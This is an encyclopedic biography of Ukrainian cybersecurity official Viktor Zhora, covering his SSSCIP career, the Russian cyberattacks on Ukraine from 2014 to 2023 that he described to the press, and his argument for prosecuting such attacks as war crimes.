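# Viktor Zhora: Career in Ukrainian Cybersecurity and the SSSCIP

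## From security engineer to deputy head of the SSSCIP, 2003–2021

Viktor (also spelled Victor) Zhora is a Ukrainian information security specialist. From January 2021 to November 2023 he was deputy head of the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine (SSSCIP), the agency that secures government communications and state information systems. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, he became one of the best-known people explaining Ukraine's cyber defence abroad. He lost the post when anti-corruption investigators named him a suspect in a software procurement case. In November 2023 The Record quoted him as confident that he could defend his name in court. The trial was still under way in September 2026, and he had not been convicted.

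### Training and private practice

Zhora graduated with honours in applied mathematics from the Institute of Physics and Technology at Kyiv Polytechnic Institute in 2003, according to his speaker biography, e-Governance Conference's *Viktor Zhora* (2022). He finished a postgraduate course at the Institute of Software Systems of the National Academy of Sciences in 2006 and co-wrote a monograph on the theory of modelling and analysing information protection systems, published in 2010. The biography credits him with nearly 50 scientific publications on information security.

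Zhora began his practical work in 2003, the year he graduated, as an architect and project manager on information security systems. The biography describes these systems as nationally important, including those protecting Ukraine's electoral systems. V2 Security's later profile, *Victor Zhora*, also highlights his work on elections in a career of more than twenty years. Neither biography specifies which parts of the electoral systems he designed or who employed him before 2012.

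From 2012 to 2021 he was co-founder and chief executive of Infosafe IT, a private security company in Ukraine. The e-Governance Conference biography ranks it among the country's leading firms in the field but lists no clients. In a July 2013 document, Doctor Web, a Russian maker of antivirus software, described a sale to Ukraine's Central Election Commission, which runs national elections. The supplier was Doctor Web's Ukrainian partner, a limited company named Infosafe. The software protected almost 3,000 workstations that served the State Register of Voters, and administrators could manage all of them from one control centre. The Commission had used Doctor Web's products since 2008. Infosafe's other business included security management systems, written security policies, protection against leaks of confidential data, and technical support. It worked as an integrator, a company that fits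 other makers' products into a client's network and keeps them working together.

It is less certain that this was Zhora's company. Doctor Web dates Infosafe's work in Ukraine to 2003, nine years before Zhora became head of Infosafe IT. The similar names and shared line of election work make a connection likely, but the published accounts do not explain how the two companies relate. The antivirus contract is therefore at best indirect evidence of what Zhora himself did. The sale took place in July 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea, when Russian security software on a Ukrainian state body's computers did not have the significance it would have had a year later.

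His own work for the Commission is better documented for the 2019 presidential election. VICE News' *Inside the massive cyber war between Russia and Ukraine* shows him at the Commission's building in Kyiv before the vote, leading a team that helped protect its network. He worried about the systems that would deliver the early results. Official results came from paper ballots, for which he was thankful, so an intruder in those systems could confuse the public on election night but not change who had won.

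The Atlantic Council's *Foreign Interference in Ukraine's Election* (2019) recorded numerous minor incidents over the two rounds of that election, but no major cyberattack. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Zhora's team. Oleksandr Danyliuk, then secretary of the National Security and Defense Council, said that the Commission's infrastructure had been under constant attack. The Council's *Oleksandr Danyliuk* (2019) gave the credit to the joint work of four state bodies: the Commission itself, the Security Service, the SSSCIP and the National Police. The attackers may also have tried less hard than they had five years earlier.

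Alongside his work at the company, Zhora was from 2012 an unpaid member, and at some point head, of the council of the Ukrainian Information Security Group, a non-governmental organisation for people in the field. He sat on the organising committees of two annual conferences, UISGCON and BSides Kyiv, and supported bachelor's and master's programmes in cybersecurity. V2 Security also lists, without dates, a UN-Singapore Cyber Fellowship and a place on a cybersecurity policy programme of the IVLP, the US government's exchange scheme for visiting professionals.

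### The 2014 break-in at the Central Election Commission

In 2019, Zhora explained his fear of an attack by pointing to the presidential election of 25 May 2014, the first after the revolution that removed Viktor Yanukovych. He told VICE News that Ukraine had then become the first country to suffer cyberattacks on its election systems. This slightly overstates the case, since hackers had already probed election systems in the Netherlands, Norway and elsewhere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine election narrowly avoided 'wanton destruction' from hackers*. But the experts interviewed for the article had never seen anyone try to wreck a national vote on this scale.

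On 21 May, four days before the vote, a pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut broke into the Commission's computers and deleted key files. The software for showing the count in real time failed for nearly 20 hours. On 22 May the group announced that it had destroyed the election's computer network and published stolen material as proof. According to Silicon UK's *Pro-Russian Hackers Attack Central Election Commission Of Ukraine* (2014), the stolen material included a large archive of emails and the technical documentation of the Commission's system administrators. On 23 May officials said they had restored the system from backups.

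The second stage was a forged result. Ukrainian officials said government experts found and removed a virus from the Commission's computers on election day, 40 minutes before results were to air live on television at 8 p.m. The virus would have shown Dmytro Yarosh, leader of the ultra-nationalist Right Sector, winning with 37 percent. He received about 1 percent, and Petro Poroshenko won outright. Then, from about 1 to 3 a.m. on 26 May, a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack used a flood of junk traffic to block the links that carried district results to the central tally. The American security company Arbor Networks tied the attack to CyberBerkut.

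Russia's First Channel aired the forged result that same evening. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, the presenter showed a screen with Yarosh on 37.13 percent and Poroshenko on 29.63, and said it had appeared on the Commission's server minutes before. She remarked that the picture was strange, then read exit polls that gave Poroshenko 55 percent and Yarosh 0.9. Euromaidan Press' *Russian hacking attempt fails, but fake election news airs* reports that Ukrainian officials considered the broadcast a planned provocation and ruled out a mistake or technical fault.

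Accounts differ on whether the picture ever appeared on the Commission's website. If the experts removed the virus in time, it should never have reached the site, but the man who then headed CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency response team, held that the attackers did post it there, 12 minutes before the polls closed. This matters for judging Russia's role, because the television channel could have copied the picture if it was on the site even briefly. Otherwise the channel must have got it some other way, which suggests coordination with the attackers. Joseph Kiniry, a specialist in voting systems, told The Christian Science Monitor in June 2014 that there was no solid proof of a virus carrying fake results at all.

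How the attackers got in is a separate puzzle, with several candidate answers:

- **Espionage malware.** CERT-UA found Sofacy on the Commission's network, a tool of the hacking group that researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear and connect with the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Its analysis of network activity put the start of the attackers' reconnaissance in mid-March, more than two months before the vote, and concluded that they had gained administrator-level access.
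- **An unknown flaw in a firewall.** CyberBerkut itself claimed to have exploited a "zero-day", a flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about, in the Commission's Cisco ASA software.
- **Help from inside.** The Security Service concluded that one of the Commission's administrators had planted a virus that let the attackers in, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian government-connected hacktivist group CyberBerkut breaches Ukraine’s Election Commission*. An anonymous security official told the Kyiv Post that somebody had partly switched off the defences from within.

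These explanations do not exclude one another. An insider or a firewall flaw would explain how the intruders got in, and Sofacy would explain what they did during the quiet weeks before they began deleting files. The evidence is strongest for the malware, which investigators recovered themselves, but its presence does not prove that the people who used it for spying also did the damage. The firewall claim relies on the word of the attackers, who had reason to want to look skilled. CERT-UA's chief doubted that an independent group could have found such a flaw, and thought that if the claim was true, a state was probably behind the group. The insider theory relies on the Security Service and an unnamed official. The service had detained suspects, at least one of whom was cooperating, but at the time of the Kyiv Post report nobody had confirmed that they were responsible for the break-in.

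The attack could not have decided the election, because Ukrainians vote on paper, officials check the votes by hand, and polling stations deliver their ballots to Kyiv. Peter Ordeshook, a political scientist at the California Institute of Technology, thought the aim was to discredit the vote among people in Russia and parts of Ukraine who had already heard that ultra-nationalists were behind the revolution. Zhora drew a practical lesson from the attack and praised paper ballots five years later.

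None of these accounts describes Zhora or Infosafe as taking part in the 2014 response. The Christian Science Monitor credits government experts with finding the virus, and CERT-UA carried out the technical investigation. Infosafe's link with the voter register in 2013 is not evidence that it was involved with the vote-counting system.

### The SSSCIP and its neighbours

The SSSCIP, which Zhora joined in 2021, had been prominent in the 2014 affair. Volodymyr Zverev, who headed the agency in 2014, announced that the attackers had prepared the malware in advance and stored it on Russian internet resources. The agency includes the State Cyberprotection Center and CERT-UA, which has existed since 2007 and investigates and reports cyber incidents. It also oversees the security regulations that state systems must meet.

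The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) is an intelligence and law enforcement service that can detain people, as it did in 2014. It has had a cyber department since 2012, according to Michigan Public (2023), and the SBU describes that department's work as fighting hacker attacks, Russian bot farms and fakes. Broadly, the SSSCIP protects and repairs systems while the SBU pursues the people who attack them. Their roles overlap, however, because the SBU also takes credit for protecting state information resources and critical infrastructure, which is close to the SSSCIP's own purpose.

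Long-standing connections to Russia among senior SBU officers had created mistrust between the government and the private sector that persisted in 2023, Michigan Public reported. Zhora, the SSSCIP's new deputy head, came from the private sector and did not share that history.

The system he joined also had known weaknesses. In 2015 the former head of CERT-UA complained that Ukraine had no unified way of monitoring its networks, so it was slow to notice intruders, and said the state needed to offer competitive salaries to hire and keep good specialists. Reform of the SSSCIP was still on the agenda in October 2021, nine months after Zhora joined, when the president approved a plan to develop it as part of the security and defence sector, according to UkrINTEI's *Реформування Державної служби спеціального зв’язку та захисту інформації України*.

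### The appointment of January 2021

Zhora's full title was Deputy Chairman of the SSSCIP on Digital Development, Digital Transformations and Digitalization, and Warsaw Security Forum's *Victor Zhora* dates his service from January 2021. The post is called chief digital transformation officer, or CDTO, for short, and its holder is the deputy head of a government body responsible for its digital projects. The government was appointing such deputies in many institutions at the time. On 12 January 2021 the Central Election Commission of Ukraine, whose network Zhora had helped to protect, advertised for a CDTO. The Commission's *Оголошення про добір на період дії карантину* (2021) lists the duties as carrying out state policy on digital transformation within the Commission, speeding up its digitalisation, and directing and checking the work of the departments involved.

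The Cabinet of Ministers controlled Zhora's post. It removed him in 2023, according to Ukrinform's *Government dismisses Special Communications Service head and his deputy*, and very probably appointed him too. It also filled the equivalent post at the defence ministry, Ukrinform's *Cabinet appoints Haiduk Deputy Defense Minister* reported. That appointee, Oleh Haiduk, headed the Information and Cyber Security Council of Ukraine, so Zhora was not the only CDTO with a background in the organised security community.

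Zhora's job at the SSSCIP was wider than that of a CDTO on the Election Commission's model, who manages an institution's own move to digital working. He supervised digital transformation projects, but he was also responsible for cybersecurity across Ukraine's digital infrastructure and oversaw CERT-UA and the State Cyberprotection Center, which dealt with attacks on state systems. He took on this role thirteen months before the full-scale invasion, after some eighteen years of building protection for those systems from outside government.

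## Explaining Ukraine's cyber defence to the world, 2022–2023

Zhora oversaw CERT-UA, so he already knew a good deal about the attacks on Ukraine when they became world news in January 2022. Over the next two years he briefed foreign reporters, sometimes through an interpreter, and gave long interviews. He also spoke at events such as *Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a conversation with him held by the British defence institute RUSI. Conrad Prince, a former director general for operations at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired it.

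This openness was partly policy. In an interview on the Alliance for Peacebuilding's website, dated 22 June 2022, Zhora said the SSSCIP had been a closed military structure for many years and that its new management was meant to make it more transparent. *Offense is the best defense*, a study of Ukraine's cyber capabilities by Shynkarenko, Sarp and Montrey for the security company Orange Cyberdefense, describes CERT-UA's frequent and detailed wartime reports as unusual and perhaps unique. The reports help other organisations protect themselves and present Ukraine to its partners as capable. This second purpose is a reason to treat Zhora's own statements with some care, since he spoke for a country that needed help from abroad and often declined to give details. However, the companies that investigated several of the attacks published their own accounts.

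### The attacks of January 2022

On the night of 13–14 January 2022, hackers attacked about 70 Ukrainian websites, many of them belonging to ministries and other government bodies. About a dozen displayed a message telling Ukrainians to be afraid. A Ukrainian company called Kitsoft had built and managed about 50 of the sites, according to Zero Day's *What We Know and Don’t Know about the Cyberattacks Against Ukraine*. The hackers got into Kitsoft's administrator panel and used the company's credentials to change its customers' pages. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through one of its suppliers.

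Zhora said the hackers had altered the pages by hand, not with a scheduled script, so several people must have coordinated the work. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine: Evidence implies Russia behind cyberattack on government websites* reported that on 14 January he ranked the attack among the worst on Ukraine in four years. John Hultquist, an analyst at the American security company Mandiant, thought even a "lightweight actor" could have carried it out.

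The same day, Microsoft detected a wiper, a program that destroys data, on dozens of computers in Ukraine. Microsoft named it WhisperGate. The program was disguised as ransomware. It overwrote the part of the hard drive that starts the operating system with a note demanding $10,000 in bitcoin, which appeared when the computer restarted. It then downloaded a second program that corrupted other files. The data could not be recovered even if the victim paid.

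At first Zhora could not say whether the WhisperGate wiper had run. He knew of government computers that had shown a ransom note and crashed, but thought ordinary ransomware might be responsible. A few days later he confirmed that WhisperGate had wiped dozens of systems at two agencies whose websites the hackers had also defaced. "They were timed," he said in Zero Day's *Dozens of Computers in Ukraine Wiped with Destructive Malware in Coordinated Attack*, arguing that coincidence was much less likely with two agencies than with one. He mentioned technical and intelligence evidence of a link but would not describe it. He called the agencies "rather important" but not critical, a word he kept for systems whose loss could affect the country's whole political and economic situation.

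By June Zhora was calling the 14 January attack the start of the active phase of the war in cyberspace. The attack also served as a warning. He said that the United States, Britain and the European Union offered help the next morning, and that a quieter period before the invasion gave Ukraine time to train response teams and improve coordination.

### The Viasat hack and two accounts of its effect

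At about 5 a.m. Kyiv time on 24 February 2022, the morning Russia's full-scale invasion began, an attack began on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Customers connect to it through modems that the operator can control remotely. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device for connecting to a private network from outside. They then reached the part of the network that manages the modems and sent genuine management commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect. Meanwhile, a flood of malicious traffic from other modems in Ukraine made it hard for customers to stay online.

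Tens of thousands of modems across Europe went offline, including most of those previously active in Ukraine. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to nearly 6,000 wind turbines. Viasat said a factory reset would repair the modems, but it shipped almost 30,000 replacements because that was the quickest way to restore service.

At a press conference that CyberScoop dates to 15 March 2022, a Le Monde reporter asked Zhora about the hack and mentioned that Ukraine used satellites for some of its communications. Zhora said he would not disclose much, but called it "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". News outlets repeated the phrase for months, and many readers took it to mean that the hack had crippled military communications. They had some reason to, because government contracts showed that KA-SAT had served Ukrainian military and police units, according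 to a Reuters report in Gulf Today, *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022).

Around September 2022, the journalist Kim Zetter asked Zhora how long the Viasat hack had affected the Ukrainian military. "No, opposite," he answered. "I was saying that that didn't have significant impact." He explained in Zetter's Zero Day article, *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, that the armed forces relied mainly on land lines, which kept working, and used satellites only as a backup. The hack had seriously damaged the satellite service, but commanders and state leaders could still coordinate.

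Some readers accused him of backtracking. Zetter checked her recording of the press conference and found that his answer had not mentioned the military. His other remarks from 2022 fit the narrower meaning. Payload reported that he told the Washington Post the hackers wanted to cut the connection between the system's customers, and in June he described the effect as Ukrainians and other Europeans losing the company's service. But he had not said in March that the impact was insignificant, as he later claimed. He had declined to elaborate when asked a question that invited a military reading.

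It is harder to establish whether he was right about the effect. Zetter's critics pointed out that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, so a satellite backup would matter most when Russia jammed their radios. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military replied that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to be huge, and that mobile networks never went down. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the hack worsened front-line communications. Viasat said the attack spared the government users it managed directly, but Ukrainian units that bought the consumer service through a distributor could still have been affected. Zhora never dismissed the hack, and in February 2023 he still called it a successful attack in terms of impact and disruption.

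### Sandworm and the power grid

Zhora spoke most often about Sandworm, a hacking group that American prosecutors link to the GRU. In late 2015, the group attacked energy companies and left about 230,000 Ukrainians without electricity. A year later, it used a program called Industroyer to cause a blackout in Kyiv.

In April 2022 the attackers tried again with a new version of Industroyer. *Industroyer2* (2022), by the Slovak security company ESET, explains that the program could send commands in a standard industrial protocol to substation equipment, including the protective relays that control circuit breakers. The copy ESET analysed contained the addresses of eight devices. The program first shut down the software normally used to run the equipment and renamed it so that it would not restart. The attackers scheduled the program to run on the evening of Friday 8 April. They also planted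 wipers on Windows, Linux and Solaris computers, probably to stop the operators from quickly regaining control and restoring power.

Zhora described the attack to reporters on 12 April. The intruders had been in the network since February, and unnamed partners had warned Ukraine of a possible compromise the day before the planned blackout. "It looks that we were very lucky," he said, according to AP's *Ukraine says potent Russian hack against power grid thwarted*. A deputy energy minister, Farid Safarov, said a successful attack would have cut off power to 2 million people. Zhora stressed that the target was civilian, a point that mattered to his later argument about war crimes. He also hypothesised that Russia had timed the attack to support its coming offensive in the east.

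The claim of complete success soon needed correcting. MIT Technology Review had obtained an earlier CERT-UA document that said hackers had temporarily switched off nine stations. Zhora replied that the document was preliminary and stood by his account. According to CyberScoop's *Russian hackers thwarted in attempt to take out electrical grid, Ukrainians say* (2022), his agency said later that day that it knew of only one affected substation, with up to nine outgoing lines, one of which might have been idle for a minute. The number nine in both versions suggests that someone had confused lines with stations.

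Six months later Sandworm did cause an outage, after breaking into another Ukrainian organisation's network. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023), Mandiant's account of the case, dates the intrusion to June 2022 or earlier. The hackers reached the server running the organisation's substation control software, an outdated version of MicroSCADA. On 10 October they loaded a disc image, a file that the computer treats as an inserted CD, and the machine ran its contents automatically. A script then used a tool that came with MicroSCADA to issue commands, probably to open the circuit breakers. Two days later the hackers released a wiper in the organisation's office network but left the control system alone. Mandiant found this odd, because wiping the control system would have hidden more of the hackers' tracks,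 and suggested that different teams had failed to coordinate.

The attack needed no specialised program like Industroyer2, and Mandiant estimated that Sandworm had prepared the industrial part in as little as two months. In *‘A year of cyberwar’ with Russia*, an edited CyberScoop interview from February 2023, Zhora agreed that Viasat and Industroyer2 were probably the year's most significant attacks. He said that hackers had probed the energy sector many times, more often once the autumn shelling began, but did not mention that one attack had cut power. He may not have been free to discuss it, since he was unsure how much he could disclose about the investigation even after Mandiant published its findings.

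### What he saw in November 2023

Mandiant published its account on 9 November 2023. The next day in Washington, Zhora gave Click Here, a Recorded Future News podcast, his fullest public analysis of how Russian methods were changing. He lost his post ten days later, so The Record published the interview under the title *In recent interview, ousted Ukrainian cyber official spoke about new Russian attacks*.

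Zhora said Sandworm still targeted critical infrastructure and government bodies but was moving from disruption to espionage and data theft. He had forecast such a shift in February. By November he considered it the main trend and thought Russia wanted information that would help it on the battlefield.

The hackers were also increasingly using legitimate programs, which security software is less likely to flag, instead of custom malware. The interviewer called this "living off the land", and Zhora agreed. Strictly, the term refers to tools already on the victim's system, such as the MicroSCADA utility in the October 2022 attack. Zhora's description was broader and included freely available open-source tools that the attackers could combine.

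Zhora attributed the growth in attacks through suppliers to better defence. If a power company is hard to enter, a hacker can look for a weaker firm that already has access to it. The interviewer cited a telemetry company that helped water and gas utilities measure consumption. Zhora said it was one of a series that also included software developers and telecom companies. His agency had proposed security rules for such suppliers.

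Zhora went further than the evidence when he took the main lesson of Mandiant's account to be that Russia often coordinates cyberattacks with physical ones. The October 2022 outage coincided with the start of a wave of missile strikes, including on the victim's city. Sandworm may have had its method ready up to three weeks earlier, so it may have been waiting for the right moment. But Proska and colleagues wrote that they lacked enough evidence to assess whether the cyberattack and the strikes were linked.

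Zhora said that the number of incidents kept growing, but that critical and high-severity ones had fallen over the previous six months. "I do hope that it reflects our defensive efforts," he said. He also warned that his people were tired and short of resources.

### How the analysis held up

The SSSCIP's annual figures, which Shynkarenko and colleagues reproduce, support his last point. The percentages in the table follow from those figures.

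| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Incidents registered by CERT-UA | 1,350 | 2,194 | 2,543 | 4,315 |
| Critical and high-level incidents | 403 | 1,048 | 367 | 59 |
| Critical and high-level share | 30% | 48% | 14% | 1.4% |

Severe incidents fell by 65 percent in 2023 and by another 84 percent in 2024, while the total number of incidents rose by 70 percent in 2024. The fall is so steep that changes in how CERT-UA collected or graded incidents might explain part of it. The counts also do not measure how much harm each incident did.

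On 12 December 2023, about three weeks after Zhora's dismissal, hackers wiped thousands of computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, in one of the most disruptive cyberattacks of the war. Millions of its roughly 24 million customers lost phone signal and internet for days. Shynkarenko and colleagues attribute the attack to Sandworm. A senior SBU official said the hackers had been inside the company's network since at least May and had probably gained full access in November, according to The Record's *Russian hackers infiltrated Ukrainian telecom giant months before cyberattack*. Sandworm therefore already had access to Kyivstar while Zhora was describing the group's turn to espionage and a decline in severe incidents.

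Zhora was right about espionage, but early. Oleksandr Potii, a later head of the SSSCIP, described 2023 as a year of destructive attacks on IT and telecom companies, with at least 11 internet providers hit. In *SSSCIP chief*, an interview with Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), he dated the gradual move to covert intelligence work to 2024. Potii also gave better evidence for Zhora's claims about suppliers and missiles. In March 2024 Ukraine uncovered Sandworm's preparations to disrupt about 20 energy, water and heating companies in ten regions. The group was using firms that made specialist software for industrial systems as a way in, and the timing coincided with missile strikes.

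In RIA's *Head of SSSCIP*, Potii reported a further shift in 2025 towards spying on the military and the defence industry. Hackers disrupted the state railway's ticket sales for several days that March, but the trains kept running. The Estonian authority judged 2025 the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack of major societal impact, but warned in *War in Ukraine's cyberspace* against drawing far-reaching conclusions from one good year, because serious attacks take long, well-hidden preparation, as the Kyivstar attack had shown.

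CERT-UA recorded no critical incidents in the second half of 2025, and high-level incidents fell by 17 percent, according to UNN's *No critical cyber incidents recorded in Ukraine by the end of 2025*. The SSSCIP cautioned that an apparent fall in attacks on the security and defence sector did not reflect the real situation. In the first half of 2026, CERT-UA handled 3,309 incidents, 9.6 percent more than a year earlier, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026). Its specialists found attackers relying more on deception than on technical complexity, Internetua reported in September 2026. Some groups built fake CERT-UA pages offering a "security update" that gave them remote access to the user's device. These methods differ from the industrial attacks that made Zhora known, but they fit his observation that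 hackers were turning to simpler means that are harder to spot.

### Good defence or a weak weapon?

Cyberattacks did far less damage to Ukraine than many experts had expected. One explanation is that Ukraine defended itself well. Another is that hacking is less useful than missiles once a war has started.

In April 2022 Zhora told reporters that people had overestimated Russia's state hackers. He gave three reasons why their attacks had not played a major role: a country that openly bombs civilian targets has little need for covert attacks, Ukraine had improved its defences with help from abroad, and an operation like Industroyer2 is difficult and takes a long time to prepare. In February 2023 he said that he too had expected highly destructive attacks, but that the impact of cyber operations could not be compared with that of conventional weapons. He said their main role was to support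 physical operations, along with espionage and psychological pressure.

Hultquist put more weight on the defence, and thought aggressive and skilled defenders were one reason the attacks had done so little. The Carnegie Endowment was less inclined to credit the defence, finding that Russia's disruptive attacks may have modestly helped the initial invasion, but that their number, impact and novelty dropped sharply within several weeks, and that they were negligible compared with the scale of the fighting.

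The cases support a mix of explanations much like Zhora's. Industroyer2 could have cut power, but a warning from partners gave the defenders time to stop it. The Kyivstar attack, which nobody stopped in time, showed that cyberattacks could do serious harm. But the hackers took at least seven months to go from entry to attack, and the network came back within days. The October 2022 operation also worked, and required months of access to switch off one organisation's substations. Missile and drone strikes on the grid, which began the same day, caused power shortages across Ukraine.

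## What he argued for: war crimes cases, volunteer hackers and security rules

Zhora thought hacking did far less damage than missiles, but he wanted the people behind some cyberattacks tried as war criminals. In the June 2022 interview for the Alliance for Peacebuilding, he said that hackers wear no insignia, can hide where they come from and do not risk their lives. He expected them to keep attacking after the conventional fighting ended. To prevent another such war, he said, countries had to punish those who started this one and build a common system of cyber defence.

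### When a cyberattack becomes a war crime

By January 2023 Ukrainian officials were gathering evidence for the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. In a Politico interview quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber-Attacks Should Be Considered War Crimes*, Zhora argued that most Russian strikes were aimed at civilians and were war crimes, so a cyberattack that supported such a strike could be one too. His example was DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company. In July 2022 Russian forces shelled one of its thermal power plants while hackers attacked its corporate network.

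He gave more examples in June 2023, in CyberScoop's *Victor Zhora on cataloging cyberwar crime evidence against Russian hackers targeting Ukraine*. Hackers had attacked local internet providers while missiles were hitting the same regions. He said an attack on the energy sector straight after a missile strike might cause deaths in hospitals. Another example was stealing personal data, if Russian forces then used it to find people in occupied territory and torture or kill them. He had described that danger a year earlier and said the likely victims were activists, veterans and members of the Territorial Defence Forces. But none of these interviews includes a case in which hacked data led to a killing, and in Urgent Communications' *Russia’s war in Ukraine shows cyberattacks can be war crimes* he was still unsure why Russia was collecting personal data on a mass scale.

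The SSSCIP selected suitable cases, collected the evidence and sent it to the court, working with the Prosecutor General's Office and foreign consultants. Zhora did not say how many cases there were, but he did have figures on the targets. Of the incidents that CERT-UA handled in 2022, 308, or 14 percent, were aimed at the security and defence sector. In the first four months of 2023, the share was less than 6 percent, or 39 out of 701. So most of the targets were outside the military, as he said. The figures are much weaker as evidence of war crimes, because they cover incidents of every severity and include espionage, such as breaking into a ministry to read its documents.

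Zhora's argument is weakest on the link between the hackers and the missiles. He called the attacks in the DTEK case "directed and planned", but the evidence he gave in public was their timing. Two attacks on one company at the same time may be one operation or a coincidence, and Mandiant could not determine which it was in the power cut of October 2022. Even if the attacks were coordinated, a prosecutor using Zhora's theory would probably have to show that the hackers knew about the strike and meant to assist it. According to Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes*, people who help with an international crime may be responsible if they do so purposefully.

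### What the court has done

Another approach is to charge a cyberattack as a crime even without a missile strike. Researchers at the Human Rights Center of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed five such cases in confidential submissions to the ICC in 2022 and 2023. *Cyberattacks as war crimes* (Verbruggen, 2024) lists them: the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015, December 2016 and April 2022, the Viasat hack, and NotPetya, a destructive program that did more than $10 billion of damage in over 60 countries in 2017. The researchers argued that these attacks either targeted civilian objects or were indiscriminate, and the laws of war prohibit both.

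The Viasat hack may be the most awkward of the five to prosecute. Ukrainian military units used the network, and in June 2023 Zhora himself cited the hack as a great example of an operation meant to disrupt the armed forces' communications. Armies may lawfully attack military communications, so prosecutors would have to focus on harm to civilian customers in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The April 2022 attack presents a different problem because defenders stopped it before it caused a blackout. That need not rule out a charge, because international criminal law also covers attempts.

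The ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced in 2023 that his office would investigate cybercrimes. In June 2024 four sources told Reuters that the ICC was investigating Russian cyberattacks on Ukrainian civilian infrastructure, according to The Express Tribune's *ICC investigates cyberattacks on Ukraine as possible war crimes* (2024). This was the first confirmation that international prosecutors were investigating attacks in cyberspace. The prosecutors were examining at least four major attacks on energy infrastructure and could go back as far as 2015. Sandworm was among the suspected groups. Ukraine's security service (SBU) was also preparing a file on the Kyivstar attack. Illia Vitiuk, who headed its cyber department, said it would first name suspects under Ukrainian law and then send the case to The Hague, according to the SBU's *GRU hackers who attacked Kyivstar identified*.

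On 3 December 2025 the prosecutor's office published a policy on "cyber-enabled crimes", which the American Society of International Law (ASIL) describes as the first major policy of its kind from an international prosecuting authority. Zhora had told an audience in Helsinki in 2023 that democracies lacked the legal instruments to treat cyberattacks as war crimes and had to create them "from scratch". The prosecutors disagreed, holding that people can commit all the crimes in the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, wholly or partly by computer. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy does not expand the court's jurisdiction. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, a law professor in Tallinn, had already defended this approach to Verbruggen, saying that reinterpreting old law is complicated but that states were hardly in a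 position to agree on new treaties.

Part of the policy suits Zhora's case well, because the office is prepared to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators" of such crimes, according to GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*. Zhora believed that every pro-Russian hacktivist group included an officer of the Russian special services, which would be very hard to prove for each group. Prosecutors may not need to prove it, since a hacker can be personally responsible even if no one can show that a state gave the orders.

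Nobody is known to have faced public charges at the ICC over these attacks. In August 2026 the pseudonymous blogger Beefeater Fella (2026), in *The Hague's Great Ukrainian Failure*, counted six publicly named Russian suspects, all still at large, and described charges over the deportation of children and attacks on civilian infrastructure, but did not mention hacking. The court can keep warrants secret, so it may have issued some for hacking that are not public. Its position became harder in October 2026, when the United States imposed sanctions on it as an institution (ZMINA, *US imposes sanctions against International Criminal Court as an institution*, 2026). Cyber investigations could suffer more than most because they rely heavily on technology companies, many of them American.

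### Why lawyers doubt that charges can succeed

Kubo Mačák, a professor of international law at Exeter, told Verbruggen that the hardest task may be proving who carried out an attack and tracing the chain of command above them, to the high standard that criminal trials require. The ICC also takes only the most serious crimes, and the effects of a cyberattack are often hard to see or measure. The Geneva Conventions ban attacks on civilian objects, but experts told Reuters it was unclear whether data counts as an object. If it does not, the ban may not cover a hacker who wipes a civilian database without causing physical damage.

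Zhora admitted that most of the people he wanted to prosecute were "hackers in uniform", and that Ukraine would have to find some way to physically reach them to put them on trial. Until then, he wanted governments to at least formally name them as responsible.

Some of the difficulties are smaller than they look. Lindsay Freeman, who led the Berkeley work, thinks intent can be easier to prove with hackers than with missiles. A gunner can claim to have been aiming at something else, but a hacker who spent six months exploring a power company's network can hardly claim to have hit it by accident. Mačák expected the court to begin with incidents that combined hacking and conventional force, because they would make both gravity and attribution easier to establish. Zhora's approach was similar.

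The attack on Kyivstar may still be a better test than the one on DTEK. It disrupted air raid sirens and stopped people from receiving warnings by text message, and the hackers had been in the network for months. Michael Schmitt, who leads work on the Tallinn Manual, a handbook on how international law applies to cyber operations, believes the attack meets the criteria for a war crime because the danger to people was foreseeable. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the hackers had coordinated with a missile crew.

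### Volunteer hackers and the missing cyber force

The same law applies to Ukraine's side. In February 2022 the government called for volunteers to join what became the IT Army, a movement that attacks Russian targets online. In June 2023 CyberScoop asked Zhora about outsiders helping Ukraine, including hackers. Without naming the IT Army, he distinguished official assistance from "unofficial volunteers". He said enthusiasm had faded but some groups were still working to reduce Russia's ability to attack. He found their effectiveness hard to judge, but called their work a great contribution to Ukraine's resilience. He described it as people's reaction to Russia's violation of international law.

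That explains why people volunteered, but it does not settle their legal position. The word "unofficial" also understates the role of the government, which started the movement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the number of civilians taking part in digital operations in this war unprecedented. Civilian hackers on both sides have hit banks, hospitals and government services. The ICRC warns that captured civilian hackers will not be treated as prisoners of war and may face trial as criminals or terrorists, and that violations of the laws of war could amount to war crimes. It drew up eight rules for them, including bans on targeting civilians and medical facilities. The IT Army and the pro-Russian group Killnet both said they would comply, according to a BBC report that Verbruggen cites.

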